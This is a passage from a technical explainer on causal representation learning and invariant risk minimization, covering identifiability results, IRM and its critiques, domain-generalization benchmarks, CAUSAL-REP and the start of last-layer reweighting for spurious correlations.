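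The learner can do the same subtraction without knowing A. The log density of normally distributed data depends on the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Subtracting the ordinary precision matrix from the one for varied animals gives a matrix whose four entries all equal −0.1875. The change in log density therefore depends on P and Q only through their sum, which equals 2A.

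For random backgrounds, the difference between the precision matrices has 0.222 and −2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Its *rank* is two because the intervention removes the N² term from the log density and adds a G² term. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) prove that the rank is one when the target of the intervention has no causes among the hidden variables, and two otherwise. The learner can therefore conclude that the second variable has a cause, which must be A.

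We can then find G using the dataset with random backgrounds, where G is uncorrelated with A. The only direction uncorrelated with P + Q in that dataset is P − Q = 2G, up to scale. The same search in the ordinary photographs gives P − 9Q = 6N, which is the wrong variable.

Without the random backgrounds, the learner could not choose between G and N, since a model with independent variables A and N fits both of the other datasets perfectly. The intervention has to break the link between animal and background. If the photographer only widened the variety of ground on which each animal stands, so that G = 0.8·A + 1.2·N, the model with A and N would still fit, with a larger variance for N.

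### Linear mixing

Squires and colleagues distinguish three strengths of intervention. A *soft* intervention changes how a variable depends on its direct causes, a *perfect* one removes that dependence but leaves the variable random, and a *do-intervention* sets the variable to a constant.

One theorem covers any number d of hidden variables, provided that the relations between them are linear, the mixing is linear, and there are at least as many measurements as hidden variables. Ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each variable are then enough to recover the graph and the variables, up to order and scale. This works even without knowing which variable each intervention changed or which dataset is the ordinary one. If any variable has no intervention, recovery is impossible in some cases, so a system of 100 hidden variables may require 101 datasets, one ordinary and 100 with interventions.

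The proof also gives an algorithm, which starts with the interventions that change the precision matrix by rank one. These are the interventions on variables without causes. The algorithm then removes the directions of these changes from all the other changes. Any change that now has rank one must come from an intervention on a variable whose causes the algorithm has already found, and the process repeats until no variables are left. With soft interventions, the algorithm recovers only which variables cause which others, directly or indirectly. In 500 simulated systems, each with five hidden variables and ten measurements, the errors shrank as the number of samples grew from 2,500 to 250,000.

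A network that stores features in superposition violates one of these assumptions because it has more variables than coordinates. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) extends the result to this case. One perfect intervention on each hidden variable is again sufficient, and in the worst case necessary. The paper uses higher-order cumulants, which are statistics beyond the variance, such as skewness. These are all zero for normal variables, so the extension requires non-normal variables.

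*Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) keeps the linear mixing but allows nonlinear causal relations between the hidden variables, as complicated as a two-layer neural network. It uses the *score*, whose entries measure how fast the log density changes with each variable. An intervention alters only the entries for its target and the target's direct causes. In the cow example, intervening on A alters one entry and intervening on G alters two, for a total of three. If the learner mistakes P and Q for the causal variables, each intervention alters both entries, for a total of four.

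So the learner can search for the linear map that makes the score change least. This rules out P and Q but not A and N, which also give a count of three. Varici and colleagues similarly need more to identify the map. If the interventions are perfect, they add a hypothesis test and recover the linear map up to scale, with a valid causal order. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning: Linear and General Transformations* (2024), a longer work, extends the approach beyond linear mixing.

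### Any smooth mixing

For photographs, g is certainly not linear. The theorems of von Kügelgen and colleagues allow any smooth mixing with a smooth inverse, and causal relations of any form. These theorems rely on comparing two different interventions on the same variable.

Suppose the photographer chooses backgrounds at random in two datasets, and greenness G is normal with variance 1 in both, with mean 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Dividing the density of a photograph in the second dataset by its density in the first cancels the term for how the mixing stretches space, as in nonlinear ICA with labelled segments. It also cancels every factor except the two for greenness, and the logarithm of what remains is G − ½. If the datasets are equally large, an ideal classifier that predicts which one a photograph came from would therefore have log-odds of G − ½, however complicated photographs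 are. Any other representation that satisfies the same assumptions must reproduce this ratio with a single coordinate, so that coordinate must be a function of G alone.

For any number of variables, the theorem has these requirements:

- The user knows the number of hidden variables.
- Their densities are smooth and never zero, and every independence between them comes from the graph.
- Each variable has at least one pair of datasets, which contain two different perfect interventions on that variable and no other. The user has to know which datasets form a pair, but not which variable they target.
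- The ratio of the two distributions in a pair always rises or always falls with the variable.

A shift in the mean of a normal variable meets the last requirement, but a change in its variance does not, because the ratio then depends on G², which is the same for G and −G. The theorem does not need ordinary data.

With two hidden variables, one perfect intervention on each is enough to identify them, provided that the user also has data collected without interventions and knows which dataset that is. The learner might otherwise match the interventions to the wrong variables, so the theorem assumes a "genericity" condition, which rules out finely tuned coincidences between the original and the changed mechanisms. The researchers conjecture that one intervention per variable is enough for larger systems too, but the number of possible mismatches grows quickly, from one with two variables to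 119 with five.

The researchers tested the two-variable case on 50 simulated systems, training a separate generative model for each of the four combinations of graph and intervention targets. In most cases the correct combination gave the highest likelihood on held-out data, and only the correct one recovered the variables, with a mean correlation coefficient close to 1. Five variables in a fixed causal order would require training 122,880 models, one for each combination of 1,024 graphs and 120 target assignments. They acknowledge that the search becomes intractable for even moderate numbers of variables.

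The scale of each recovered variable is arbitrary, so the representation cannot be used to predict the exact outcome of an intervention. It does preserve the strength of each causal link, if strength is defined as how much the joint distribution would change after cutting the link and replacing the cause's input to the effect with an independent copy of the cause.

### Paired data

The datasets so far contain different photographs under each condition. Paired data are more informative because they show the same case twice. Suppose that a cow with A = 1 stands on ground with G = 0, so P = 1 and Q = 1. Someone then lays green turf, which raises G to 1, and takes another photograph with P = 2 and Q = 0. Only P + Q, which is 2 both times, and its multiples stay constant, so this one pair identifies the direction as well as a whole dataset would. If someone instead pastes a camel over the cow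 with an image editor, the background stays the same, so P − Q is the direction that stays constant.

The same idea works with two instruments that measure one system at the same time. Each instrument's measurements depend on some of the hidden variables, and any variables the two share must have the same value in both. A learner can train one encoder per instrument and require their encodings of the same moment to match. The encodings must also stay informative, because encoders that always output zero would match perfectly.

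This recovers the shared variables only as a block, without separating them from one another. Smaller blocks need pairs in which less changes.

Researchers often call paired data "counterfactual", a word that usually refers to something that did not happen. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, object that both photographs in a pair really exist, so paired data can be a weaker requirement than an intervention. Whether it is weaker depends on the field. A photographer can take two pictures of the same cow, but reading a cell's RNA normally destroys the cell, so a biologist cannot usually measure the same cell before and after a treatment. Squires and colleagues chose to study unpaired data partly because it is more realistic in biology.

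### Matching what stays the same

Yao and colleagues argue that most of these methods look for a representation with a property that certain hidden variables keep from one dataset to another, and that the property depends on the kind of data. They show that 30 published identifiability results are special cases of a single theorem.

| Data | What stays the same | In the cow photographs |
|---|---|---|
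| Paired views | The value of each unaffected variable | One cow before and after the turf |
| Interventions on single variables | The distribution of variables that the target does not affect | The range of animals when backgrounds are random |
| Time series with interventions | How untouched variables depend on the previous moment | The way a cow walks while the light changes |
| Several prediction tasks | The variables that the tasks share | Naming the species and judging the age both need the animal |
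| Several domains | The error of the best predictor built on the right variables | Body shape works equally well in two countries |

The last row includes invariant risk minimization.

The theorem requires that the coordinates the encoder selects have the property in every dataset concerned and keep all the information about the variables that share it. The encoder then recovers those variables as a block, with nothing else mixed in. The user has to know which datasets share a property and, in general, how many variables share it. Variables that never share any property with another dataset cannot be recovered unless they are independent of the recovered ones and the encoder loses no information.

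The theorem also requires that no mixture including a variable from outside the block has the property. Suppose we compare the ordinary photographs with a set that has random backgrounds, and the greenness G has variance 4 in the second set. The animal score A has the same distribution in both sets, but so does 1.875·A + G, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 7.52. Matching distributions across these two datasets therefore cannot separate the animal from the background, and the theorem does not apply. Yao and colleagues note that other researchers make similar assumptions under names such as "sufficient variability". The unification is useful because it puts these assumptions in one place, but researchers still have to establish the condition for each new problem.

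This also affects a new result from Yao and colleagues, that one imperfect intervention per variable is enough to recover the variables, assuming the causal order of the targets is known. In the cow example, the photographer who only widened the variety of backgrounds made an imperfect intervention, and the model with A and N still fitted. The further condition has to exclude such cases.

Their other main claim is that finding the variables and finding the graph need different assumptions, and that the properties that identify variables do not have to come from interventions. To show this, they invented a "nintervention", which has no causal meaning. In a chain Z1 → Z2 → Z3, they replaced the distribution of Z2 but let Z3 keep responding to the old value of Z2, which no real action could do. The distributions of Z1 and Z3 stayed the same, and an autoencoder that matched distributions across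 the datasets recovered both, with R² values of 0.863 and 0.872. It did not recover Z2 (R² = 0.065).

Recovering the causal graph requires a representation in which each variable has its own coordinate. It also requires either interventions or an assumption about the form of the causal relations, such as that each variable is a function of its causes plus noise. Interventions that leave a variable partly dependent on its causes generally show only whether one variable causes another, not whether it does so directly.

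This mostly helps feature selection. Invariant causal prediction needs the right variables but not the causal graph, so data from environments that differ in messy ways could be enough to learn those variables.

### A light tunnel with known causes

The simulations above follow each method's own assumptions, so they test the mathematics and the code more than the method's usefulness. For a fairer test, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a physical apparatus, a closed tunnel with a lamp at one end and a camera behind two rotating polarising filters. They controlled the five causal variables, which are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The filters dim the light by a factor that depends on cos² of the difference between their angles, and reflections from the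 frames show each angle separately.

The problem is solvable, because a network trained on labeled images recovers all five variables. It is also simple, since a small network can imitate the camera convincingly. Gamella and colleagues built a noiseless simulator of this kind to check whether a failure came from the real apparatus. A computer sets the causal relations between the five inputs, so the test concerns only the assumptions about mixing.

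They chose one method from each of three families. The first, contrastive causal representation learning, assumes linear causal relations with normally distributed noise, a nonlinear mixing, and one intervention on each variable. They gave it 10,000 images from each of six conditions. The second, CITRIS, uses time series with labels showing which variable someone has just changed.

| Method and measure | Perfect score | Simulated | Real |
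|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: mean correlation coefficient | 1 | 0.891 | 0.285 |
| Contrastive: errors in the graph | 0 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| CITRIS: R² for each variable from its own coordinates | 1 | 0.120 | 0.092 |
| CITRIS: highest R² from another variable's coordinates | 0 | 0.636 | 0.620 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on the simulator but failed on the real images, where five runs from different random starting points also gave very different graphs. Five variables have only ten pairs, so 7.6 errors mean that most of the graph is wrong. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in the real images, since the method assumes that the mixing has none. The noise in the tunnel changes with the filter angles, so it is not the simple additive kind that is easy to handle in theory and that Yao and colleagues mention a standard way to remove.

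CITRIS failed even on the simulator. Its creators had used the true causal variables to choose among trained models. Gamella and colleagues skipped this step because a real user would not have those variables, and skipping it may have contributed to the poor result.

The third method works with several views of the same moment. The four views were the camera image, a group of light and current sensors that respond only to the lamp, and two sensors that each read one filter angle. The method recovered the three colours from the image and the light sensors. It did not recover the angles from the image and the angle sensors, although each angle sensor measures its angle almost perfectly. The sensor encoders had learned their task, but the image encoder had not learned to extract the angles. This happened on both simulated and real data.

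So two of the three failures had little to do with the difference between the real tunnel and its simulator. Gamella and colleagues say they cannot rule out training, network design or too little data as causes, although they searched widely over settings, reproduced the original synthetic results, and got help from some of the methods' creators. They also corrected the paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello, one of the researchers behind the unification, mainly to clarify that different inputs do produce different images.

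The test covers three methods and one apparatus, and it does not contradict any theorem. It is still strong evidence that someone who applies an existing method of this kind to images should not expect to get the causal variables. In a more complicated scene, the user would also have no list of true inputs to check the results against, and so could miss the failure.

### Cancer cells and ants

The evidence from outside the laboratory is more indirect. Squires and colleagues applied their algorithm to RNA measurements from 90,000 lung-cancer cells, each with one of 83 mutated versions of the gene KRAS. The mutations served as interventions.

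They first fitted a model to ten of the mutations and 100 genes, then used it to simulate data with a known answer. The algorithm recovered that answer, but it needed between one million and 100 million simulated cells, far more than the real experiment had. They then ran the algorithm on all 83 mutations and the 83 most variable genes. Five mutations at two positions known to drive cancer turned out to act on hidden variables with many effects. The researchers also computed the hidden variables for 589 lung-cancer patients, and five of the variables were associated with survival at a significance level of 0.1 after correction for multiple tests.

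They rightly describe this output as exploratory, because an association with survival does not show that a hidden variable is a cause, or even that it is a real variable. The method also assumes that each mutation changes a single mechanism. All 83 mutations are in one gene, so they are unlikely to each have their own mechanism.

Yao and colleagues' ecological example uses videos of ants in groups of three. Biologists had exposed some groups to a chemical to learn whether it changed how often the ants groomed each other. People had labelled only a minority of the data, so a network had to label the rest. If the network makes different mistakes for treated and untreated ants, the estimated effect of the chemical will be wrong even if the network's accuracy is high.

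Yao and colleagues trained a classifier to minimise its total error plus λ times the variance of its error across videos, which pushes it to do equally well on each. They repeated every setting 20 times. When people had labelled only some of the videos, ordinary training (λ = 0) gave a bias as large as the true effect of the chemical. With λ = 100 the bias fell to 20% of the effect on average. Larger penalties eventually made the classifier worse, and a small labelled validation set was a reasonable but imperfect guide to the best λ.

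This is a gain on a real scientific problem, but it does not show that the network found causal variables, because nobody knew the true hidden variables and the penalty only encourages equal errors. The paper that introduced the ant benchmark had already found that the experiment did not meet the assumptions of existing methods for paired views and for interventions.

### Whether anyone can check the assumptions

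The most common objection to causal representation learning is that users can rarely tell whether its assumptions hold. They must assume they know the number of hidden variables, that the mixing is invertible, and that each intervention changed exactly one variable. The number is hard to know because the theorems require any common cause of two hidden variables to be counted as well. As von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge, this can make the system very large, which makes an invertible mixing less plausible.

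The theory also risks being circular. A photographer who can change the background and nothing else already has a variable called "background" and can label photographs with it directly. The theory is most useful to people who can act on a system without knowing what they are changing, such as a biologist with a collection of drugs, but they cannot be sure that each action changed only one thing.

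Some violations of these assumptions can be detected. In the linear setting, an intervention on one variable changes the precision matrix by a matrix of rank one or two. If the rank is three or more, the action must have changed several variables, or some other assumption is wrong. Squires and colleagues turn this into a statistical test, and suggest filtering out drugs that are not selective. Passing the test does not confirm the assumptions, because changing two variables without causes at once gives a matrix of rank two, as does intervening on a single variable that has a cause.

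Yao and colleagues reply that users should start from what they know to be unchanged in their own problem and build the method around that, instead of looking for data that fit a published theorem. They use the ant study as an example. This approach makes the assumptions easier to state and defend, because a biologist can judge whether a set of videos shows the same behaviour under different lighting. However, the theorem also requires that no mixture of behaviour and lighting stays unchanged across the videos, and the biologist still cannot judge that.

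Gamella and colleagues think that the field has responded to the shortage of real applications mostly by weakening the assumptions of its theorems, and has given too little attention to robust and reproducible software. Their results support this view, since two of the methods failed on a simulator without noise. The theory also has gaps that matter for ordinary data. Yao and colleagues do not cover discrete variables, such as an animal's species, or provide guarantees for finite samples, which include every collection of photographs.

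## Learning a representation and its causal part together

A classifier doesn't need to recover the hidden variables and then choose among them. To recognise a cow on a beach, a network has to ignore whether there is grass, but it doesn't need a coordinate that measures grass. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, trains the representation and removes its unstable part in a single step. It needs labels and a record of which environment each example came from, but not a list of variables, a causal graph or any knowledge of what changed between environments.

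### The objective and the penalty

As before, Φ turns the input into a representation, and the readout w turns the representation into a prediction. Let R_e be the average loss in environment e. IRM looks for the Φ and w that minimise the total loss

Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ)

on the condition that, in every environment, no other readout on top of Φ has a lower loss than w. An engineer who retrained the readout on one country's photographs alone would then get the same w for every country. For squared error and cross-entropy, with no limit on the form of w, this means that the average label for a given representation value is the same in every environment where that value occurs. A representation that includes the amount of green fails, because green is stronger evidence for "cow" where 90% of cows stand on grass than where 80% do. A true cause passes even if the noise in the outcome varies, whereas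 invariant causal prediction would reject it.

Training a network under this condition is hard, because each environment adds an optimisation problem inside the main one. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. The obvious penalty, the squared distance between w and the best readout for each environment, works poorly. Suppose the representation is (X1, c·X2), where X1 is the cause and X2 the effect from the earlier two-variable example, and w ignores the second coordinate. As c shrinks, the best readout gives that coordinate a weight proportional to 1/c. The penalty therefore grows without limit as the representation approaches the right answer, then drops to zero at c = 0, so gradient-based training cannot reach that point by reducing the penalty.

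The gradient of the loss with respect to w works better, since it is zero when w is the best readout and changes smoothly with c. One loophole remains. Dividing the representation by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same but makes the gradient tiny. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing w at the number 1, so that Φ outputs the prediction itself. Their practical objective, IRMv1, is

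Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · g_e²],

where g_e is the derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w at w = 1. It measures whether scaling all the predictions up or down would lower the loss in environment e. With squared error it equals 2(E[Φ²] − E[ΦY]). In the two-variable example, it is 0 in both environments for the predictor X1. For X2/10 it is only 0.02 in the environment with b = 10, but 24 in the one with b = 20, where the predictions are twice as large as they should be. With λ = 0, IRMv1 is ordinary training, and a larger λ gives up more training accuracy for stability.

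### Why the theorem needs so many environments

The earlier figure of about d − r + d/r environments, for d observed numbers and a representation that keeps r independent directions, comes from the theorem behind IRM. The theorem assumes that the outcome is Y = Z1·γ + ε, where the noise ε is independent of the causes Z1. The spurious variables Z2 may depend on Z1 and ε in any way. The learner sees X, a linear mixture of Z1 and Z2 from which some linear map recovers Z1. If the same readout is best for a linear representation Φ in that many sufficiently different environments, it is best in all other environments.

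The number comes from the following count:

1. Let x be the difference between the weights that the predictor puts on the d observed numbers and the weights that give the causal prediction Z1·γ. The predictor is right if x = 0.
2. The condition on the readout implies that, in every environment, Φ maps the vector E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε] to zero. These averages vary, so each environment supplies its own vector.
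3. Φ keeps r of d directions, so the vectors that it maps to zero fill a space of d − r dimensions. Some Φ can always accommodate the vectors from d − r environments.
4. The vector from any further environment has to satisfy r equations to lie in that space. A wrong predictor has d adjustable numbers in x, enough to satisfy d equations, or d/r further environments. Beyond that, only x = 0 generally works.

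The theorem does not require normal data or particular kinds of intervention.

### Two experiments

In the first experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues simulated an outcome with ten causes and ten effects in three training environments, labelled 0.2, 2 and 5 by the value of a parameter that sets the size of some of the noise. They ran eight set-ups, one for each combination of three choices. The learner saw either the 20 variables or a scrambled mixture of them. A hidden variable either influenced the causes, the outcome and the effects, or was absent. The noise that changed between environments was either in the outcome or in its effects. They used environment 5 to choose λ.

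IRM estimated the weights most accurately in all eight set-ups. In most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM) in this literature. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the variables, so it put little weight on the effects but made large errors on the causes. IRM achieved its results with three environments, far fewer than the theorem's worst-case requirement. With 20 observed numbers, that requirement is 12 environments for a representation with ten directions and 39 for one with a single direction. However, the simulated data followed the theorem's linear model, apart from the hidden variable.

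The second experiment, Colored MNIST, became a standard test for such methods. The images show handwritten digits, and the network has to predict whether the digit is below 5. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, then coloured each digit red or green according to the resulting label. They swapped the colour for 20% of the images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. A rule based on colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in testing, while a rule based on the digit is right 75% of the time in every environment.

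| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The network trained with IRM made little use of the colour, and its accuracy came within about six points of that of a network trained without colour. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the comparison with ordinary training favoured IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment. They chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily.

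### Backgrounds that pass the test

The theorem assumes a representation that already satisfies IRM's condition in enough environments, so it doesn't cover which predictor IRM selects when there are fewer. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study this for a classification problem in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. Each image has causal features, whose distribution for a given label is the same in every environment, and background features, whose averages for a given label vary between environments. With linear mixing and more environments than background features, IRM's best solution ignores the background, under mild conditions. With no more environments than background features, some predictor that uses the background generally also satisfies IRM's condition. It has a lower training loss than the causal predictor, so IRM selects it.

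Background features that are each unstable can combine into one that looks stable across the training countries. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and one causal feature has the label as its mean. Two background features, grass and sky, have means of 2 and 1 times the label in the first country, and 1 and 2 times the label in the second. All three features have independent noise with variance 1. The combination (grass + sky)/√2 has a mean of 2.12 times the label in both countries, so its best readout is the same in both. It classifies 98% of the images correctly, compared with 84% for the causal feature, but only 2% in a country where grass and sky both have the opposite relationship to the label. Adding a third training country where the grass and sky means are both 2 times the label would rule out the combination, because its mean there would be 2.83 times the label.

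Real photographs have many more than two background features. With 10 causal and 500 background features, Rosenfeld and colleagues' result requires 501 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem requires about 551 for a representation with 10 directions. Few datasets come from that many countries, hospitals or years.

The problem is worse for nonlinear networks. In high dimensions, almost all the images from an environment have backgrounds inside a ball around that environment's average background. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the background inside these balls and uses it everywhere else, as an ordinarily trained predictor would. With 1,000 background features, one version of the construction leaves fewer than 3 in 100 trillion training images outside the balls, so the IRMv1 penalty is practically zero. But if a test environment's backgrounds are different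 enough, almost all its images fall outside the balls. If the background's links to the label also reverse strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong on about 97% of the images.

This existence proof shows that the objective does not distinguish such a predictor from the right one, but not that training would find it, which would require the network to learn a boundary around each training environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues' more practical point is that IRM has a guarantee only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, and in that case ordinary training should also do well.

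### A penalty that checks only the scale

The criticism by Kamath and colleagues applies even with unlimited data and any number of environments. They reduce Colored MNIST to two inputs, the digit's class and the colour, each recorded as +1 or −1. The digit disagrees with the label with probability α, the same in every environment, and the colour disagrees with probability β, which varies. Consider predictors that output a when digit and colour both point to +1 and b when the digit points to +1 but the colour to −1, with the signs reversed in the opposite cases. With squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

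a²(1 − α − β + 2αβ) + b²(α + β − 2αβ) = a(1 − α − β) + b(β − α).

Both sides change linearly with β, so an equation that holds in two environments holds in all of them, and adding environments excludes nothing. With α = 0.1 there are four solutions:

| a | b | Uses colour? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | no |
| 0.956 | 0.294 | yes |
| 0.294 | 0.956 | yes |

The second solution is correct. The last two pass because the readout in IRMv1 is a single number, so the penalty only measures whether the predictions have the right overall scale. Predictions that are too confident on some images can cancel out predictions that are too cautious on others.

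With training environments β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, a strict penalty selects the third solution because it has the lowest training loss of the four. In a test environment with β = 0.9, the third solution's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the right solution. Solving the equation for other values of α shows that the colour-dependent solutions exist only when α is below about 0.15. The original Colored MNIST has α = 0.25, so this failure could not have appeared there.

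The problem was milder in neural networks trained on images with the harder settings. IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss, although the calculation predicts that IRMv1 would be worse.

Kamath and colleagues also found that the exact condition is fragile. They took three environments in which the right predictor satisfies the condition and changed the flip rates by at most 0.005, as random sampling might. After the change, only the predictor that always outputs 0 satisfied it. A moderate λ tolerates such noise, but they know of no principled way to choose λ.

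### Comparisons with ordinary training

The choice of λ turned out to decide much of the evidence. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, both of whom also worked on the original IRM paper, compared nine training methods on seven image datasets under identical conditions. They trained 45,900 networks, held out one environment at a time for testing, and chose each method's settings in three ways. Their average accuracies were:

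| Data used to choose the settings | Colored MNIST: ordinary | Colored MNIST: IRM | All seven: ordinary | All seven: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| A training environment left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM has a clear advantage on Colored MNIST only in the last row, which uses a method of choosing settings that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider valid. Models that rely on colour do well on held-out images from the training environments, so choosing settings by performance on those images tends to select ones under which the penalty has little effect. Across all seven datasets, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point.

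Later papers report similar results. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports average accuracies of 63.3% for ordinary training and 61.6% for IRM on the five datasets that do not use handwritten digits. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), IRM reaches 21.5% accuracy on Colored MNIST when the link between colour and label reverses, and ordinary training reaches 21.1%. None of the other established methods in the comparison exceeds 28%, while the paper's new method reaches 59.9%.

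The main reply to the benchmark is that most of its datasets lack the kind of change between environments that IRM corrects for. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of change. In the first, the images change but the way the label depends on the image does not. A predictor that uses the whole image is then stable, so ordinary training and IRM approach the same predictor and need about the same amount of data. This probably describes a benchmark whose environments are photographs, cartoons and sketches with human labels. In the second, a spurious feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it. Ordinary training then stays wrong however much data it gets, while IRM approaches the right predictor.

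The experiments compared IRM with ordinary training on the original Colored MNIST and three new versions of it. The two methods did about equally well on the version where the link between colour and label came only from how the images were selected. IRM did better on the other three, but where colour and label shared a hidden cause, its error was still 45%, hardly better than guessing, against 70% for ordinary training.

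The reply explains the ties but does not answer Rosenfeld and colleagues, because Ahuja and colleagues' guarantee assumes environments as diverse as those in the single-direction case of the original theorem. If the outcome is a polynomial of degree p in the causes, the number of environments required grows with the p-th power of the number of observed dimensions.

Recent work still relies on stability, but more cautiously. For the ant videos, Yao and colleagues penalized the variance of the error across environments. This penalty belongs to the same family as IRMv1, and the objections of Rosenfeld and colleagues apply to it too. The 2025 method of Gu and colleagues, which works on named columns, lets the user adjust the strength of the invariance requirement. Raising it moves the estimator gradually from the most accurate predictor towards the causal one, so a user who expects moderate changes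 can stop partway. Neither method guarantees that a deep network trained on a handful of environments will keep only causal features.

### Features that are necessary and sufficient

Many datasets have no environments to compare. In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2024) propose CAUSAL-REP, a method that works on a single dataset and scores a representation by how well it would control the label. They assume that annotators produced the labels by looking at the images, so that the image causes the label and nothing else influences both. This assumption fits the cow photographs but not the task of predicting an illness from the symptoms it causes.

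A feature is *sufficient* for the label "cow" if adding it to a photograph without a cow would change the label to "cow". It is *necessary* if removing it from a photograph of a cow would take the label away. Grass is not sufficient, and the feature "cow's head and four legs" is not necessary, because hiding one leg removes the feature but leaves a recognisable cow. The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) is the probability that the label would be "cow" with the feature and would not be "cow" without it.

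Nobody can observe both versions of the same photograph, so the PNS has to be bounded from the outcomes of interventions:

PNS ≥ P(Y = y | do(Z = z)) − P(Y = y | do(Z ≠ z)).

Suppose 90% of photographs would get the label "cow" if they contained a cow's shape, and 5% would get it if they didn't. At most 5% would get the label either way, so the label depends on the shape in at least 85% of the photographs, and in exactly 85% if adding the shape never removes the label. For grass, the two percentages would be about equal, so the bound would be about zero.

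This calculation requires defining what it means to set a feature, the same problem that arose with total cholesterol. Wang and Jordan let C stand for whatever the parts of an image have in common, such as its overall design. They set a feature by replacing the photograph with a random one that has the same C and the desired feature value. This definition is precise, but it makes the score depend on the collection of photographs. For example, they point out that a dog's face is not necessary for the label "dog" if most of the photographs without a visible face show dogs that have turned away.

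With this definition, ordinary data can give the bound. The method compares images with and without the feature among those that have the same C, then averages over C. Suppose half the photographs show farms, and fences appear in 80% of the farm photographs and 20% of the others. Annotators write "cow" for 90% of the farm photographs and 10% of the others, whether or not there is a fence. Overall, 74% of the photographs with a fence get the label and 26% of those without, a gap of 48 points. Within each kind of scene the gap is zero, so the fence scores zero. If the label matches the animal's shape 95% of the time in both kinds of scene, the shape scores 0.9.

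CAUSAL-REP turns this into a training procedure:

1. Fit a model that summarises each image in a few numbers, such as a variational autoencoder, and use the summary as C.
2. Search for a representation whose coordinates each have a high bound, given the other coordinates. The search can cover neural networks or, as in classical feature selection, subsets of the original columns.
3. Penalise coordinates that C predicts too well, and representations that depend on too many pixels.
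4. Train a new predictor on the representation alone, without C.

The third step is there because the bound requires a feature to vary among images with the same C. It also limits what the method can find. Wang and Jordan acknowledge that if a necessary and sufficient feature is a source of the correlations between pixels, C will absorb it and the representation will miss it. They mention backgrounds and textures. By the same reasoning, the representation might also miss a cow that fills half the frame, since its outline affects thousands of pixels.

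On a version of Colored MNIST with only the digits 3 and 8, CAUSAL-REP's accuracy stayed close to the theoretical maximum as the link between colour and label grew stronger, while an ordinary network's fell quickly. Its advantage was smaller on photographs of faces. In five tests where a link between two facial attributes reversed after training, it scored between 52% and 59%, only one to three points above an ordinary network.

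The text experiments compared the method with logistic regression on film and book reviews, using one test set similar to the training data and another designed to expose reliance on spurious words.

| Reviews | Similar test set: logistic regression | Similar test set: CAUSAL-REP | Spurious words exposed: logistic regression | Spurious words exposed: CAUSAL-REP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-L | 66.9% | 64.5% | 59.1% | 64.2% |
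| IMDB-S | 83.6% | 68.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% |
| Kindle | 85.0% | 61.8% | 46.8% | 57.2% |

CAUSAL-REP was more stable, but on the Kindle reviews it lost 23 points on familiar data to gain 10 on the harder set.

CAUSAL-REP drops both a core and a spurious feature if they always occur together in the training data, as when every cow stands on grass and no camel does. Two features that always agree but depend on different pixels can be independent given C only if C determines both. Neither feature then varies among images with the same C, so the method cannot compute a bound for either. Wang and Jordan accept this loss because no method could separate the two features from such data alone. An ordinary network would keep whichever feature was easier to learn. The face photographs come close to this case, since only men had goatees. When the link between being male and having a goatee weakened in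 the test set, CAUSAL-REP identified goatees with 73% accuracy. The plain variational autoencoder's representation, which does not try to exclude spurious features, reached 87%.

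## Reweighting, masking and removing features in a trained network

Invariant risk minimization and CAUSAL-REP select features while training the representation. It often takes less computation to start with a network already trained in the ordinary way and change which of its features affect the prediction. A user can fit a new readout that weights the features differently, mask some coordinates by setting them to zero, or project a direction out of the representation. These methods can't add a feature that the network lacks, so they depend on ordinary training having learned the core feature as well as the spurious one.

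### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ordinary training usually does learn both. One of their main examples is Waterbirds, whose creators pasted photographs of birds onto photographs of land and water. Only 240 of the 4,795 training photographs show a bird on the wrong background, and an ordinary network does badly on birds of this kind. Their method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), replaces nothing but the readout:

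1. Train the network on all the training data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the readout and freeze everything else.
3. Take labelled photographs that the network has not trained on, and sort them into groups by label and background. Keep all of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each of the others.
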